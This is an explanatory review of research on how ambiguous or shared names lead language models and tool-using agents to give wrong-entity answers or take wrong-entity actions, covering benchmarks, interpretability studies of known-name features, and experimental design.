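# How Entity Ambiguity Produces Factual Errors in Language Models and Agents

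## Ambiguous references and the errors they lead to

Entity ambiguity arises when a name or description fits more than one entity, such as a person, place, organisation or document. "Washington" can mean a US state, a capital city or George Washington, and an office may have several people named Alex. People usually work out which one is meant from context, or they ask. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, face the same problem when a user types an ambiguous name. If the model picks the wrong person, its answer is false. An agent, which is a language model that can use software to send messages or change records, can make the same mistake and email a stranger or delete the wrong file.

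### One request, two mentions

*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* by Babu and Indukuri (2026) gives the example request "email Alex about the launch". An entity is any particular thing that someone can refer to, such as a person, an account or a calendar event. "Alex" and "the launch" are mentions, the words that refer to entities. The referent of a mention is the entity the speaker meant by it. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), points out that strictly speaking it is the speaker who refers, by uttering the word. So the user's intention determines which Alex is the right one, and everything the agent can read, including the address book, is only evidence about that intention.

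The candidate set of a mention contains the entities that still fit after the agent has used the request, the earlier conversation and the records it can search. An address book with three Alexes may yield only one candidate if two of them have left the company. Babu and Indukuri count a mention as ambiguous when its candidate set has more than one plausible member. This definition depends heavily on what counts as plausible, and they acknowledge that annotators may disagree about when a reference is clear enough to act on.

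### From words to an answer or an action

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of asking who wrote *The Origin of Species*. Training on many questions and answers makes "Charles" a likely continuation, and once "Charles" is in the text, "Darwin" becomes likely too. This process does not require the model to list the people who share a name and choose among them. The network may do something similar internally, but it would take experiments to find out. Because each new token becomes part of the model's input, an early token that fits one person with the name makes further text about that person more likely.

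The model writes tool calls in the same loop. The developer describes the available operations, the model writes a structured request with a tool's name and arguments, and other software carries it out. Anthropic's *How tool use works* gives sending an email as an example of an action that the model can describe in prose but only a tool can perform. A prose reply can leave it unclear who "Alex" is, but the recipient field of an email tool needs an address, so the model has chosen a person, rightly or wrongly, by the time it has written the call. Some tool calls, such as a search of an address book or a customer database, only read data.

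Three techniques aim at grounding, which means tying an answer or action to an outside source or record that someone can check. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system fetches documents and the model answers from them. Jurafsky and Martin note that this lets the model use private material, such as a user's email, that should not have been in its training data. Entity linking maps a mention to one identifier in a database of entities, or to "none of these". *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (2026) gives a model a similar task as a multiple-choice question whose last option is "None of above". A knowledge graph is a database of entities with identifiers and typed relations between them, usually stored as triples such as (David Guetta, occupation, DJ).

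### Four situations behind a doubtful name

In resolvable ambiguity, several entities fit the words, but the available context singles one out. In true ambiguity, the context doesn't settle the question, and only the speaker can say which entity is meant. The same pair of names can present either kind of ambiguity, depending on the available evidence. In *When Names Cross Scripts*, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested models on records of people from the Mongol world, including two historical figures whose names both appear as Oghul Qaimish. Only dates, kinship and political setting tell them apart. Five models judged five such pairs. From the names alone, none of the 25 judgements was correct. With descriptions drawn from the sources behind each record, 24 were correct and the other was an abstention. Five pairs are too few to estimate a rate, but the difference was large even though the names were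 the same in both tests.

Jurafsky and Martin illustrate true ambiguity with a request for "the box" in a room with two boxes. A person would ask, "Which one?", but they write, citing 2024 research, that language models tend to avoid such questions. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Choosing a model* recommended larger models for ambiguous requests because they ask when needed, and warned that the small Haiku models might infer missing arguments. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the newest Claude and GPT models don't act when a search result signals a second match, but still act when the result doesn't show it.

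In the reverse case, one entity has several names. *On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) contrasts "Obama", which may mean Barack or Michelle, with "Māori All Blacks" and "New Zealand Maori Rugby", which are the same team. The second case isn't strictly ambiguous, because each name refers to only one entity, but it still leads to errors. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested this by changing only the name in a question. Pythia-12B, an older open model, correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ but answered "actor" for Jack Back, Guetta's pseudonym. In a preliminary test, the same model gave inconsistent results on 23.7% of question pairs that differed only in the name.

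Finally, the model may not know the name at all. For *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) invented 62,411 plausible terms and names, checked that none occurred in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents, and asked models about them. Six mid-sized open models failed to abstain 33.4% of the time when asked what the invented thing meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked only whether it existed. Rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The low rates somewhat overstate how well models recognize invented names, because models that abstained often on those names also tended to abstain more on real ones. The invented names belong to events, works and places, so applying the result to unfamiliar people is an assumption, though a plausible one.

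Chen and Zhang distinguish unknown names from ambiguous ones. If a database has no entry for a person, the system should say that it has no information. If the database has full entries for two people and the available evidence doesn't show which one a record concerns, asking the user will usually resolve the ambiguity.

### What goes wrong afterwards

A student might ask "Who is Michael Jordan?" and mean Michael I. Jordan, the machine-learning researcher at Berkeley. If the model describes the basketball player, it has picked the wrong entity, though every sentence may be true of the player. If it describes a Berkeley professor with six NBA championships, the error is conflation, which means attributing facts about one entity to another or blending several entities into one. Readers can tell the two errors apart by checking whether the whole reply is true of a single entity. The second reply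 is not, although each of its parts is true of someone.

Confabulation is a fluent, confident statement that the model has no basis for, such as a claim that Jordan won a prize when neither Jordan did. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, give the word a narrower meaning that experimenters can test. They take a question that a model has answered wrongly and ask it again with different phrasings, instructions and sampling settings, using about ten variants by default. If the model answers any variant correctly, they call the original error a semantic illusion, since the model could access the knowledge. If it never answers correctly but admits uncertainty on at least one variant, they label the case expressed uncertainty and do not count it as a hallucination. They call the error a confabulation only if the model gives a confident wrong answer to every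 variant. The label therefore depends on how many variants the experimenter tries, because another phrasing might always produce the right answer.

The test helps sort naming errors. The "actor" reply for Jack Back would be a semantic illusion if swapping one name for another counts as rephrasing. The test works poorly for true ambiguity because it needs one correct answer for comparison, and "Who is Michael Jordan?" has none until someone says which Jordan they mean.

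A wrong-entity action is a tool call that uses the right tool on the wrong target, such as an email sent to the wrong Alex. Babu and Indukuri therefore score tool and target separately. When a request is truly ambiguous, they count any concrete action as unsafe, even a lucky guess, because the user never specified a target. Under this strict rule, their error rates partly measure guessing. The rule seems right for deletions but harsh for opening a document. The main difference between wrong actions and wrong answers is that actions are harder to repair. A student will notice an unexpected answer about basketball, but a user may never learn that an email went to the wrong Alex.

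### Two mentions, one guess

An action that depends on several references is correct only if the agent resolves all of them correctly. Suppose an agent is asked to email Alex about the launch and attach the launch plan, and the evidence leaves three possible Alexes and two possible versions of the plan. The most likely Alex has a probability of 0.5, and the most likely version has a probability of 0.6. If the two are independent, the probability of each combination is the person's probability multiplied by the document's, so the most likely combination has a probability of 0.3.

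| | Newer plan (0.6) | Older plan (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Chen (0.5) | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Alex Kumar (0.3) | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| A third Alex (0.2) | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The best guess, Alex Chen with the newer plan, gets both right 30% of the time, exactly one wrong 50% of the time, and both wrong 20% of the time, even though each choice on its own was at least 50% likely to be right. For *k* independent mentions with best-guess probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, the chance of a fully correct action is *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ. With five mentions at 0.9 each, that chance is about 0.59.

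An agent that can ask only one question should ask "Which Alex?" A truthful answer raises the chance of identifying both the person and the plan correctly from 0.3 to 0.6, while a truthful answer to "Which plan?" raises it only to 0.5.

The two mentions are often dependent, because particular documents tend to go to particular people. With the same probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, the chance that both best guesses are right can be anywhere from 0.1 (0.5 + 0.6 − 1) to 0.5 (the smaller of the two). It is 0.5 if the user always wants the newer plan when writing to Alex Chen. When the mentions are dependent, evidence about one is also evidence about the other, so a system that resolves them together can be more accurate than one that resolves each separately.

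If the probabilities are correct, a better model could not improve on the 30% with the same evidence. Only more evidence could, and when the reference is truly ambiguous, that evidence has to come from the user.

### What would show that ambiguity caused the error

An agent that emails the wrong Alex need not have been misled by the shared name. It might have copied an address from an earlier task, or garbled the right one. To find out, keep the request, the instructions and the tools fixed, run the task many times with one Alex in the address book, then add a second and run it again:

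effect of the competitor = error rate with the competitor − error rate without it

If the agent misaddresses 4% of emails when there is one Alex and 24% when there are two, the second Alex accounts for 20 percentage points. Measuring these rates requires repeated runs because sampling can make the same model act differently on the same input. The increase depends on the situation as well as the model, since an agent that has to choose between two equally likely people will be wrong half the time however good it is.

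Zhao and colleagues took 87 tasks from a retail customer-service benchmark and added a second customer with the requester's name and zip code. When the lookup returned the added customer first, a group of earlier agents changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, an error that was impossible without the added customer. The error never occurred when the same lookup returned the requester first, so having a namesake in the database was not enough to cause it. They note that because they assigned what each search displayed, they can attribute differences in outcomes between displays to the display itself. But the agents chose whether to open the second record, so the link between opening it and holding back from changing an account is only an association.

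Tests of agents can fully meet the standard because the experimenter controls every record, but not all of them do. Babu and Indukuri wrote 60 tasks across eight conditions, from unambiguous to truly ambiguous, and a difference between two conditions may be partly due to the wording or type of task.

Testing how a namesake affects a model's answer is difficult because experimenters can't practically remove the basketball player from the training text and retrain the model for one question. Instead, they change the question or the accompanying documents, as Chen and Zhang did when they added source evidence to the bare names. This measures the effect of the evidence, which is slightly different from the effect of the namesake.

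Studies of model internals are mostly correlational, but matched questions bring them closer to causal evidence. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to rewrite clear questions as ambiguous ones. One variant replaced a name with one that several famous entities share and also removed the phrase that determined the answer. This changes two things at once, and the new name may also be more or less familiar to the model being studied than the old one.

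Cases from deployed systems offer a single run with no comparison. They can establish that an error happened and what its consequences were, and good logs may rule out other explanations, but they can't show how often the error would occur without the namesake. Trials of remedies compare runs with and without the remedy, which is the right comparison for deciding whether to adopt it. This comparison is weaker evidence about the cause of the errors, because a remedy that supplies more text or makes the agent more cautious may also reduce errors unrelated to names. Testing with and without the remedy, both when the namesake is present and when it is absent, would separate these effects, because a remedy that works by resolving ambiguity should remove mainly the errors that the namesake added.

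## What studies of model internals show about names

Researchers can read the numbers that a model computes while it processes a name, change some of them, and see whether the answer changes. They have mostly used this method to study why a model answers or declines a question about a particular name, and very rarely to study which entity the model picks when several share a name.

### Reading and altering activations

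A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which revises it. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers and 2,048 numbers per token. A part of each layer called attention moves information between tokens, so the list at "Jordan" can include information from "Michael" and earlier words such as "NBA".

Researchers usually study a name through the model's activations at the name's last token. Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025), in *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, tested how much of a name they could recover from those activations alone. Their best models reproduced up to 65% of names exactly, and names common in the training data were recovered more reliably. The rate for random three-token sequences was only 9%, which suggests that models treat names as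 units. But recovering the words "Michael Jordan" doesn't reveal which Michael Jordan the activations represent.

Single activations are hard to interpret, because each one plays a part in many unrelated computations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate, simpler network that rewrites the whole list as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₙdₙ

Here x is the list of activations, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction (a list as long as x), and each a is the strength of that direction, which is zero for most of them. Training minimises the squared distance between x and its reconstruction, plus a penalty for using many directions at once. Each direction with its strength is a feature. Training doesn't specify what the features should mean, so researchers label each one by looking at the texts on which it is most active, and the label is their interpretation.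 The reconstruction can also miss much of the variation in the activations. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) used an autoencoder with 32,768 features, 50 of them active at a time, that captured only about half of it.

A feature that is active during an error may not have caused it, so researchers change the model's activations to test for a causal effect. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction d to the activations x, giving x + αd. In activation patching, they copy activations from the model's run on one prompt into its run on another. Very large changes in any direction can disrupt a model, so careful studies also test random directions as a control.

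### Known names and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that separate known names from unknown ones. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and asked Google's Gemma 2 models (2 and 9 billion parameters) about their attributes. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two attributes right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and dropped the rest. They acknowledge that a few lucky guesses could put an unfamiliar name in the known group.

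For each feature they then computed a separation score:

score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

A feature active on 90% of known names and 10% of unknown ones would score 0.8. They computed the score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types. This rules out a feature that only detects famous basketball players. They found the best features in the middle layers. The known-entity feature was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", while the unknown-entity feature was active on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

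The researchers next steered the chat version of the 2-billion-parameter model on 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four entity types. Removing its direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals, while strengthening the known-entity feature reduced them only slightly. In one example, the unaltered model refused a question about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but invented an answer when the known-entity feature was strengthened. The researchers counted refusals, so their evidence about invented attributes is less direct. Still, a model with no information about a player can do little except invent an answer when it stops refusing. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

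The features also affect how the model retrieves facts. Some attention heads, the components that copy information between tokens, extract attributes from a name, and they attend more strongly to known names. Steering with the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention even for known names. When asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering shifted the answer only slightly.

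### A default refusal that recognition suppresses

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024, and traced more of its steps. They built an imitation of the model out of 30 million features and drew graphs showing which features strengthen or weaken others on a given prompt. Because the graphs describe the imitation, the researchers checked the graphs by altering features in the real model.

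One prompt was about the sport played by Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model. Without the chat format, the model continued the sentence with "Pickleball". In a chat, it responded with an apology and a statement that it could find no record of such a person. According to the graph, the chat format itself activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen that activation. When the name is Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model answers "Basketball".

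The interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. When they suppressed those features on the Jordan prompt, it sometimes replied with words such as "Underspecified". But activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, and the interventions that worked had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The study shows that this suppression can happen but not how often, because their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes.

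### A familiar name with few facts behind it

This account explains one way models confabulate. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It answered with "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and co-author of the study, it said it couldn't confidently name one.

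The known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though less than for Jordan, and inactive for Batson. Suppressing them strongly enough on the Karpathy prompt produced a refusal. Recognising the name seems to have been enough to prevent a refusal, even though the model lacked the particular fact. Once the model had begun to answer, a well-known paper from the right field was a likely continuation.

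A model can recognize a name and still get a particular fact about the person or thing it refers to wrong. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got two of its attributes right, however many others it got wrong. They also found a feature in a Gemma chat model that is more closely tied to the question. It was active just before the answer, and its activation tended to differ between correct and wrong replies. Given one reply of each kind, the feature would rank them correctly about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This makes it useful, but too weak to catch most errors without many false alarms.

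The Karpathy answer also counts as conflation because it credits him with other people's work. But Lindsey and colleagues explain it as a reasonable guess, not a mix-up between Karpathy and someone else. A conflated answer is therefore poor evidence that the model confused two people.

If a user asks where a local dentist called Michael Jordan went to university, the famous name might activate the known-entity features and suppress a refusal, so that the model makes up a university. The model might have declined to answer if the dentist were called Michael Batkin. This prediction is plausible, but neither study tested it. Researchers could test it directly by asking the same questions about the dentist under a famous and an unfamiliar name, then suppressing the known-entity features to see whether the extra confabulations disappear.

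### Small models with the opposite default

Refusal isn't the default in every model. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 235 correctly, answered 402 wrongly and declined 147. All the refusals were on questions about the period after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model never refused any of the 153 obscure questions about earlier facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, and it got 102 of them wrong. Kazei concludes that this model answers by default and that refusing is the special state.

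Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Haiku, declining 97.5% of the post-cutoff questions it failed to answer correctly. Kazei suspects the cause is later training, because Llama 3's developers trained it to refuse questions it had answered confidently and wrongly. That fits the data, but the two model families also differ in other ways. A larger Qwen model can help rule out size as an explanation for Kazei's finding about how well activations predict correct answers, but not for the difference in refusals.

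Kazei also searched Qwen's feature dictionary for a feature that marks confabulation and found none. The features most associated with wrong answers reflected topic and phrasing. This is expected if confabulation is just the ordinary process of answering with the fact missing. But the dictionary covers only one layer and captures half of the variation, so such a feature could exist outside it.

The steering results help check the earlier ones. In 30 cases where the model had answered wrongly, Kazei pushed its activations towards refusal by about 0.9 times their size. The new reply opened like a refusal in 97% of cases, but only 30% of the replies were refusals, and the rest went on to answer. Forcing the model to begin with the same words, without changing its activations, worked about as well. Pushing in the other direction turned 77% of refusals into wrong answers and left 93% of correct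 answers correct. This steering direction therefore controls how a reply opens but has little effect on whether the model knows the fact.

Ferrando and colleagues' near-100% figure could be somewhat too high because they detected refusals by searching for stock phrases. They may have counted some replies that opened with an apology and then invented an answer. In Gemma 2 2B, moderate steering along Kazei's refusal direction, which differs from Ferrando and colleagues' feature, turned 40% of wrong answers into real refusals, compared with 3–20% for random directions.

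### How far apart two bearers of a name are

A model that recognises a name still has to connect it to the right entity. Sakata and colleagues tested whether activations distinguish entities that share a name. They ran about 160,000 labelled sentences through five models, the newest being Llama 3 8B, and recorded the activations at the last token of each mention. These models process text from left to right, so the researchers entered each sentence twice and used the second copy, where the activations could also reflect the words after the name.

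They then drew a cluster around the average position of each entity's mentions. Purity is the share of points in the cluster that belong to the entity, and inverse purity is the share of the entity's points that fall inside the cluster. Suppose Barack Obama has 10 mentions and the cluster contains 12 points, 9 of them his. Purity is 9/12 = 0.75, inverse purity is 9/10 = 0.9, and the combined score is

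F1 = 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 / (0.75 + 0.9) ≈ 0.82

A score of 1 means that the entity's mentions are completely separate from everyone else's.

For ambiguous names, the models' best layers reached overall scores of 0.8 to 0.9. In Llama 2 7B, the score rose from 0.38 before the first layer to 0.87 at layer 8. Mentions of Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start but clearly separated by layer 8. So even fairly old models use context to separate namesakes. But before scoring, the researchers compressed the activations to 20 dimensions with a method that uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the entities. High scores therefore show that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it. The measure also can't detect a confusion between two people if the data contain only one of them.

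Sakata and colleagues tested more directly whether Llama 2 13B can use its internal representations of entities. They asked the model whether "X" referred to, for example, San Diego or San Francisco, and replaced the activations at "X" with those from a real mention of one of the two cities. The model chose correctly up to about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It did slightly better on entities that were better separated, but the correlation was only about 0.18, or roughly 3% of the variance, so separation is a weak predictor of whether a model will identify an entity correctly.

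One reason may be that the distance between activations is a poor measure of how well a model distinguishes two meanings. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) studied ordinary words such as "bank" in three models of up to 32 billion parameters. The activations for the two senses were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved closer again in the late layers, where the predictions differed most. When the researchers swapped activations between the two contexts, the predictions moved towards the other sense. Roughly 65–80% of the ten most likely next words matched the other context after a swap in the middle layers, compared with about 95% after a swap in the late layers.

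A swap just before the output replaces almost everything the next prediction depends on, so the late-layer figure is weaker evidence than the middle-layer result that the activations carry the sense of a word and that the model uses it. It is unclear whether the same holds for two people who share a name, because two politicians called Obama may not differ in topic and grammar the way the senses of "bank" do.

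### Features labelled "entity confusion"

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *HalluSAE*, came closer to errors involving names, at least in how they labelled features. They ranked features in Gemma 2 9B by how much each directly raises the score of the wrong token relative to the correct one. From the top 50, they picked out four that were active almost only on false statements. One was most active on mix-ups such as Tesla with Edison and Newton with Einstein, and they describe it as driving "entity confusion". Another was most active when the model swapped Tolkien with Rowling or Jobs with Gates.

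The labels are based on the ten or so examples that activated each feature most strongly. Nine of the ten were false statements for the Tesla feature and all ten for the Tolkien feature, partly because the researchers chose features that were active on false statements. They did not steer these features to see whether the confusion would appear or disappear. The confused pairs also have similar roles rather than similar names. Tesla and Edison were both inventors, and a model could swap them simply because both names are likely in the same sentence. A classifier built on 100 such features detected false statements well, so the features are useful for detection even if their causal role is unclear.

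### The missing experiment

Most interventions on names learned in training compare known names with unknown ones. They support the claim that recognising a name can trigger confabulation. To show that a model gives a false answer because it retrieved the wrong bearer of a name, an experimenter would have to change which of two known bearers it retrieves without changing the name. Behavioural tests can't do this, but they do show how often models choose the wrong reading of an ambiguous name. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) reports that this happens about 15% of the time on average.

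A search found no such intervention, though one may exist. Several related studies change which entity a model picks from a prompt, but in all of them the entities have different names and the prompt supplies the facts. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) swapped activations to study how models attach attributes to entities in a text. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) found that models locate an entity partly by its position in the prompt, and by position alone when the other cues point to something that isn't there. *Slot Machines* (2026) swapped activations between people in a list to test whether the model would name Carol instead of Alice as the tall one.

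Other experiments keep the word the same or change the referent, but don't combine the two in the way needed to answer the question. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) showed that a repeated "France" carries different information in each position, but both mentions refer to the same country. In *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023), swapping activations between two contexts changed how strongly a model preferred the correct referent. That paper studied masked language models, which fill in a blank instead of writing from left to right. Scott and colleagues come closest because they studied single words with two meanings, but they used common words, not names.

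The missing experiment looks feasible with existing tools. A researcher would first check that the model knows several facts about both Michael Jordans, then write one prompt about the basketball player and one about the Berkeley professor, with the clue before the name in each. They would then copy the activations at "Jordan" from one prompt to the other and ask for a fact. A birthplace would be a better test than a field of work, because the topic hardly predicts it. If the model switches from "basketball" to "machine learning", the copied activations may have carried over only the topic. As a control, the researcher could copy activations from a prompt about a different machine-learning researcher, which should transfer the topic but not the professor's birthplace.

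## Controlled tests of answers about shared or ambiguous names

Researchers can count how often a model answers about the wrong entity without examining its internals. In the tests below, the model answers from its training or from a short text in the prompt, so it can't pick up a namesake's biography from a retrieved web page. A wrong answer may still have causes other than ambiguity. The model may have learned little about the right entity (obscurity), or it may default to a more famous one (popularity). The tests differ a lot in how well they separate these causes.

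### Forty-nine names with two readings

Sedova and colleagues chose 49 names that can mean a company or something else, such as Apple, Jaguar, Amazon and Tesla. They tested six models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B. To check that the models knew both meanings, they stated the type in the prompt, as in "Tell me about fruit Apple", and kept only names for which every model could describe both. This makes it much less likely that errors on the ambiguous names come from a model not knowing an obscure entity.

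They then asked for a property that fits only one reading, so the model could resolve the ambiguity. For example, Apple the company has a founding year, but the fruit does not. They scored only whether the model chose the right reading, so a wrong year for the company still counted as a success. For comparison, they asked again with the type included ("company Apple"). To find each model's preferred reading, they asked it to group a list of names by what the names had in common, and noted whether it treated them as companies.

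| Reading the question calls for | Name alone | Name with its type |
|---|---|---|
| The model's preferred reading | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| The other reading | 74.5% | 85.1% |

Stating the type in the question cut the average error rate across both readings from 20% to 9.5%, so only about half of the errors depended on leaving the type out. When asked for the birth date of "a person Boeing", Mixtral replied that Boeing was a corporation. Models favoured their preferred reading by 14 points when the question stated the type and by 11 points when it didn't, so the preference seems to operate even when the wording is clear. Some errors may also be reasonable responses to odd questions, such as those about the gender of Amazon and the "level of abstractness" of Zenith.

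Sedova and colleagues link the preference to popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. Boeing the company was nearly 1.5 times as popular as its founder, and no model gave the founder's birth date when asked for Boeing's. For Tesla and Disney, where the person was more popular, models tended to choose the person. This is only a correlation, and page views are a proxy for how often each reading appears in the training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) measured exposure in the training text directly and compared it with popularity ratings from two open OLMo models. Its result makes exposure a more plausible explanation for the preference, although rating popularity is a different task from choosing between two readings of a name.

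*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) provides better causal evidence. It kept multiple-choice questions fixed and changed how famous the wrong options were, and accuracy varied widely. In one case, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chose Marguerite of Valois over the correct but less famous Marie de' Medici. The two women have different names, so popularity can produce a wrong-entity answer without any ambiguity. A test of shared names that doesn't hold popularity constant will count some of these errors as ambiguity errors.

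The size of the popularity effect varies between models. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout on entities from three popularity groups. Llama 4 Scout recalled less than 10% of the facts in every group, so popularity had little effect on its recall. None of these later studies repeats the 49-name test, and the accuracy figures from that test shouldn't be applied to current models.

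A rerun could use a control from *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026). That study gave 36 models a person's name with a short description of their role, and credited an answer only if it included a specific, correct fact that the description didn't reveal. If a model fails with the description, it probably doesn't know the person. If it succeeds with the description but fails without it, the name alone wasn't enough to identify the person.

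Sedova and colleagues also asked the models to confirm their own answers, and no model confirmed all of them. GPT-3.5 denied that Walt Disney was born on December 5, 1901, and then gave that date as the correct one. Asking a model to confirm its answer was a poor check on whether it had identified the right entity, at least for models of that generation.

### When adding names leads to false merges

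The Mongol-history benchmark comes closer to isolating the effect of a name. Chen and Zhang gave models 108 pairs of historical records, half of which concerned the same person, and asked whether each pair matched. The models judged every pair twice, once from descriptions alone and once with the names restored. Because the pairs and descriptions stayed the same, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain a change in the answers. However, the second version also restored labels for language and script, which could also have affected the answers.

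Qwen3-8B, a small open model, judged 94.44% of pairs correctly from the descriptions and 87.96% once it saw the names. Its errors rose from 6 to 13, as ten correct judgements became wrong and three wrong ones became right. This drop in accuracy could be chance. If names had no systematic effect, each changed judgement would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 10 to 3 would occur about 9% of the time.

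All 13 of Qwen's errors merged two different people. It wrongly merged 24% of the 54 pairs of different people and made no errors on the 54 pairs that were the same person. Chen and Zhang read the explanations Qwen gave with its errors. In five of the ten new errors, Qwen claimed without support that one name was an alias or transliteration of the other. In four, the explanation mentioned a conflict, such as different dates or roles, but Qwen still answered "same".

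When given both names and descriptions, Qwen was right on every pair that Chen and Zhang had marked in advance as having identical or nearly identical names. It wrongly merged people only in pairs whose names looked less alike. Names can thus lead a model to override good evidence, but here Qwen seems to have treated two different names as variants of one, rather than merging people because they shared a name.

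The newer models in the test did not have this problem. Restoring the names raised the scores of GPT-5.6 Terra, Luna and Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash by 6 to 19 points, to 99% or 100%, and their only remaining failures were two abstentions. On a larger set of 316 pairs, when given only the names, GPT-5.6 Sol abstained 96% of the time and Gemini 83%, and both were right whenever they answered. Qwen never abstained and was right 67% of the time. But the instructions offered "ambiguous" as an answer, so these rates don't show that the models would point out the ambiguity without that option.

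Obscurity matters less in this test than in a test of memory, because the descriptions supply the facts. Chen and Zhang checked for an effect of fame only on pairs that referred to the same person, so their check can't show whether fame contributed to Qwen's false merges, which all involved different people. With names alone, better-known people were clearly easier for just one of the five models, GPT-5.6 Luna.

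### Personal names that look like something else

A model can also mistake a person for a thing. In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 real personal names that are one letter away from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. They put each name into short texts where it could refer to a person or a thing, such as "I managed to find traces of Adomite at the work site." Adomite is a surname that resembles adamite, a mineral. They then asked 12 models to pick out the personal names, as a privacy tool would before removing them.

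GPT-5 found 97% of common American first names but only 72% of the unusual names, and 12% of those that resemble minerals. GPT-5-mini found 86% of the unusual names. Llama 3.1 8B found 87% but more often reported names that weren't there. Models often classified the same name differently in different texts.

People also found the texts difficult. Pham and colleagues surveyed 204 volunteers about names that models often misclassify. The volunteers recognised 97% of ordinary names as personal names, but only 66% of the often-misclassified names and 33% of the mineral-like ones among them. Many of the models' "errors" are therefore sensible readings of ambiguous text.

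This test mixes ambiguity with obscurity. Pham and colleagues removed any name that also belonged to a real place or thing, so none is spelled exactly like "Adomite", and a model that knew the surname could get it right. The comparison names were the most popular American first names, so the gap may reflect rarity, resemblance or both. A third group of names, equally rare but not resembling anything else, would separate the two. Models found organisation-like and bacteria-like names more reliably when the names had more Google results, but for mineral-like names, most models' recall fell again among the most frequent names, which rarity alone doesn't explain.

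Models made these errors partly because they didn't consider that the word might be a name. When Pham and colleagues added a warning about unusual names and one worked example, in which "Italys" was a woman's name, the share of names that Gemini 2.5 Flash found rose from 78% to 95%. The example closely resembled the test items, so an ordinary warning would probably help less.

They also tested the prompts of Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising conversations with Claude without private details. The unusual names leaked into 3.9% of summaries, and into 18.2% when the user's message included a request to keep the name intact. Common names leaked into 7.6% with or without the request, mostly because of true name collisions such as Austin and Virginia, which are also places.

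Newer models have closed most of the gap in recognition. Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash found 92–93% of the unusual names without reporting any false ones, and Pham and colleagues concluded that the benchmark needs to be harder.

### Pronouns with two possible referents

Pronoun tests can use everyday objects, so a model's errors are unlikely to come from the objects being obscure. In *It Depends*, Ellinger and Groh (2025) mentioned a helicopter and a drum and then asked, "Why can it fly?" Only the helicopter can fly, so the meaning of "it" is clear. A harder version also mentioned an owl, so "it" could mean the helicopter or the owl. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek v3, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B in five languages.

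When only one referent fit, every model gave an acceptable reply more than 90% of the time. When two fit, a reply counted as acceptable if it covered both, expressed uncertainty or asked which one the user meant. GPT-4o met this standard 81% of the time in English, while GPT-4o-mini stayed below 13%. Models that failed usually picked one referent and explained how it flies. The scoring is strict, since a user who meant the owl would be happy with an answer about owls, but it does detect models that guess.

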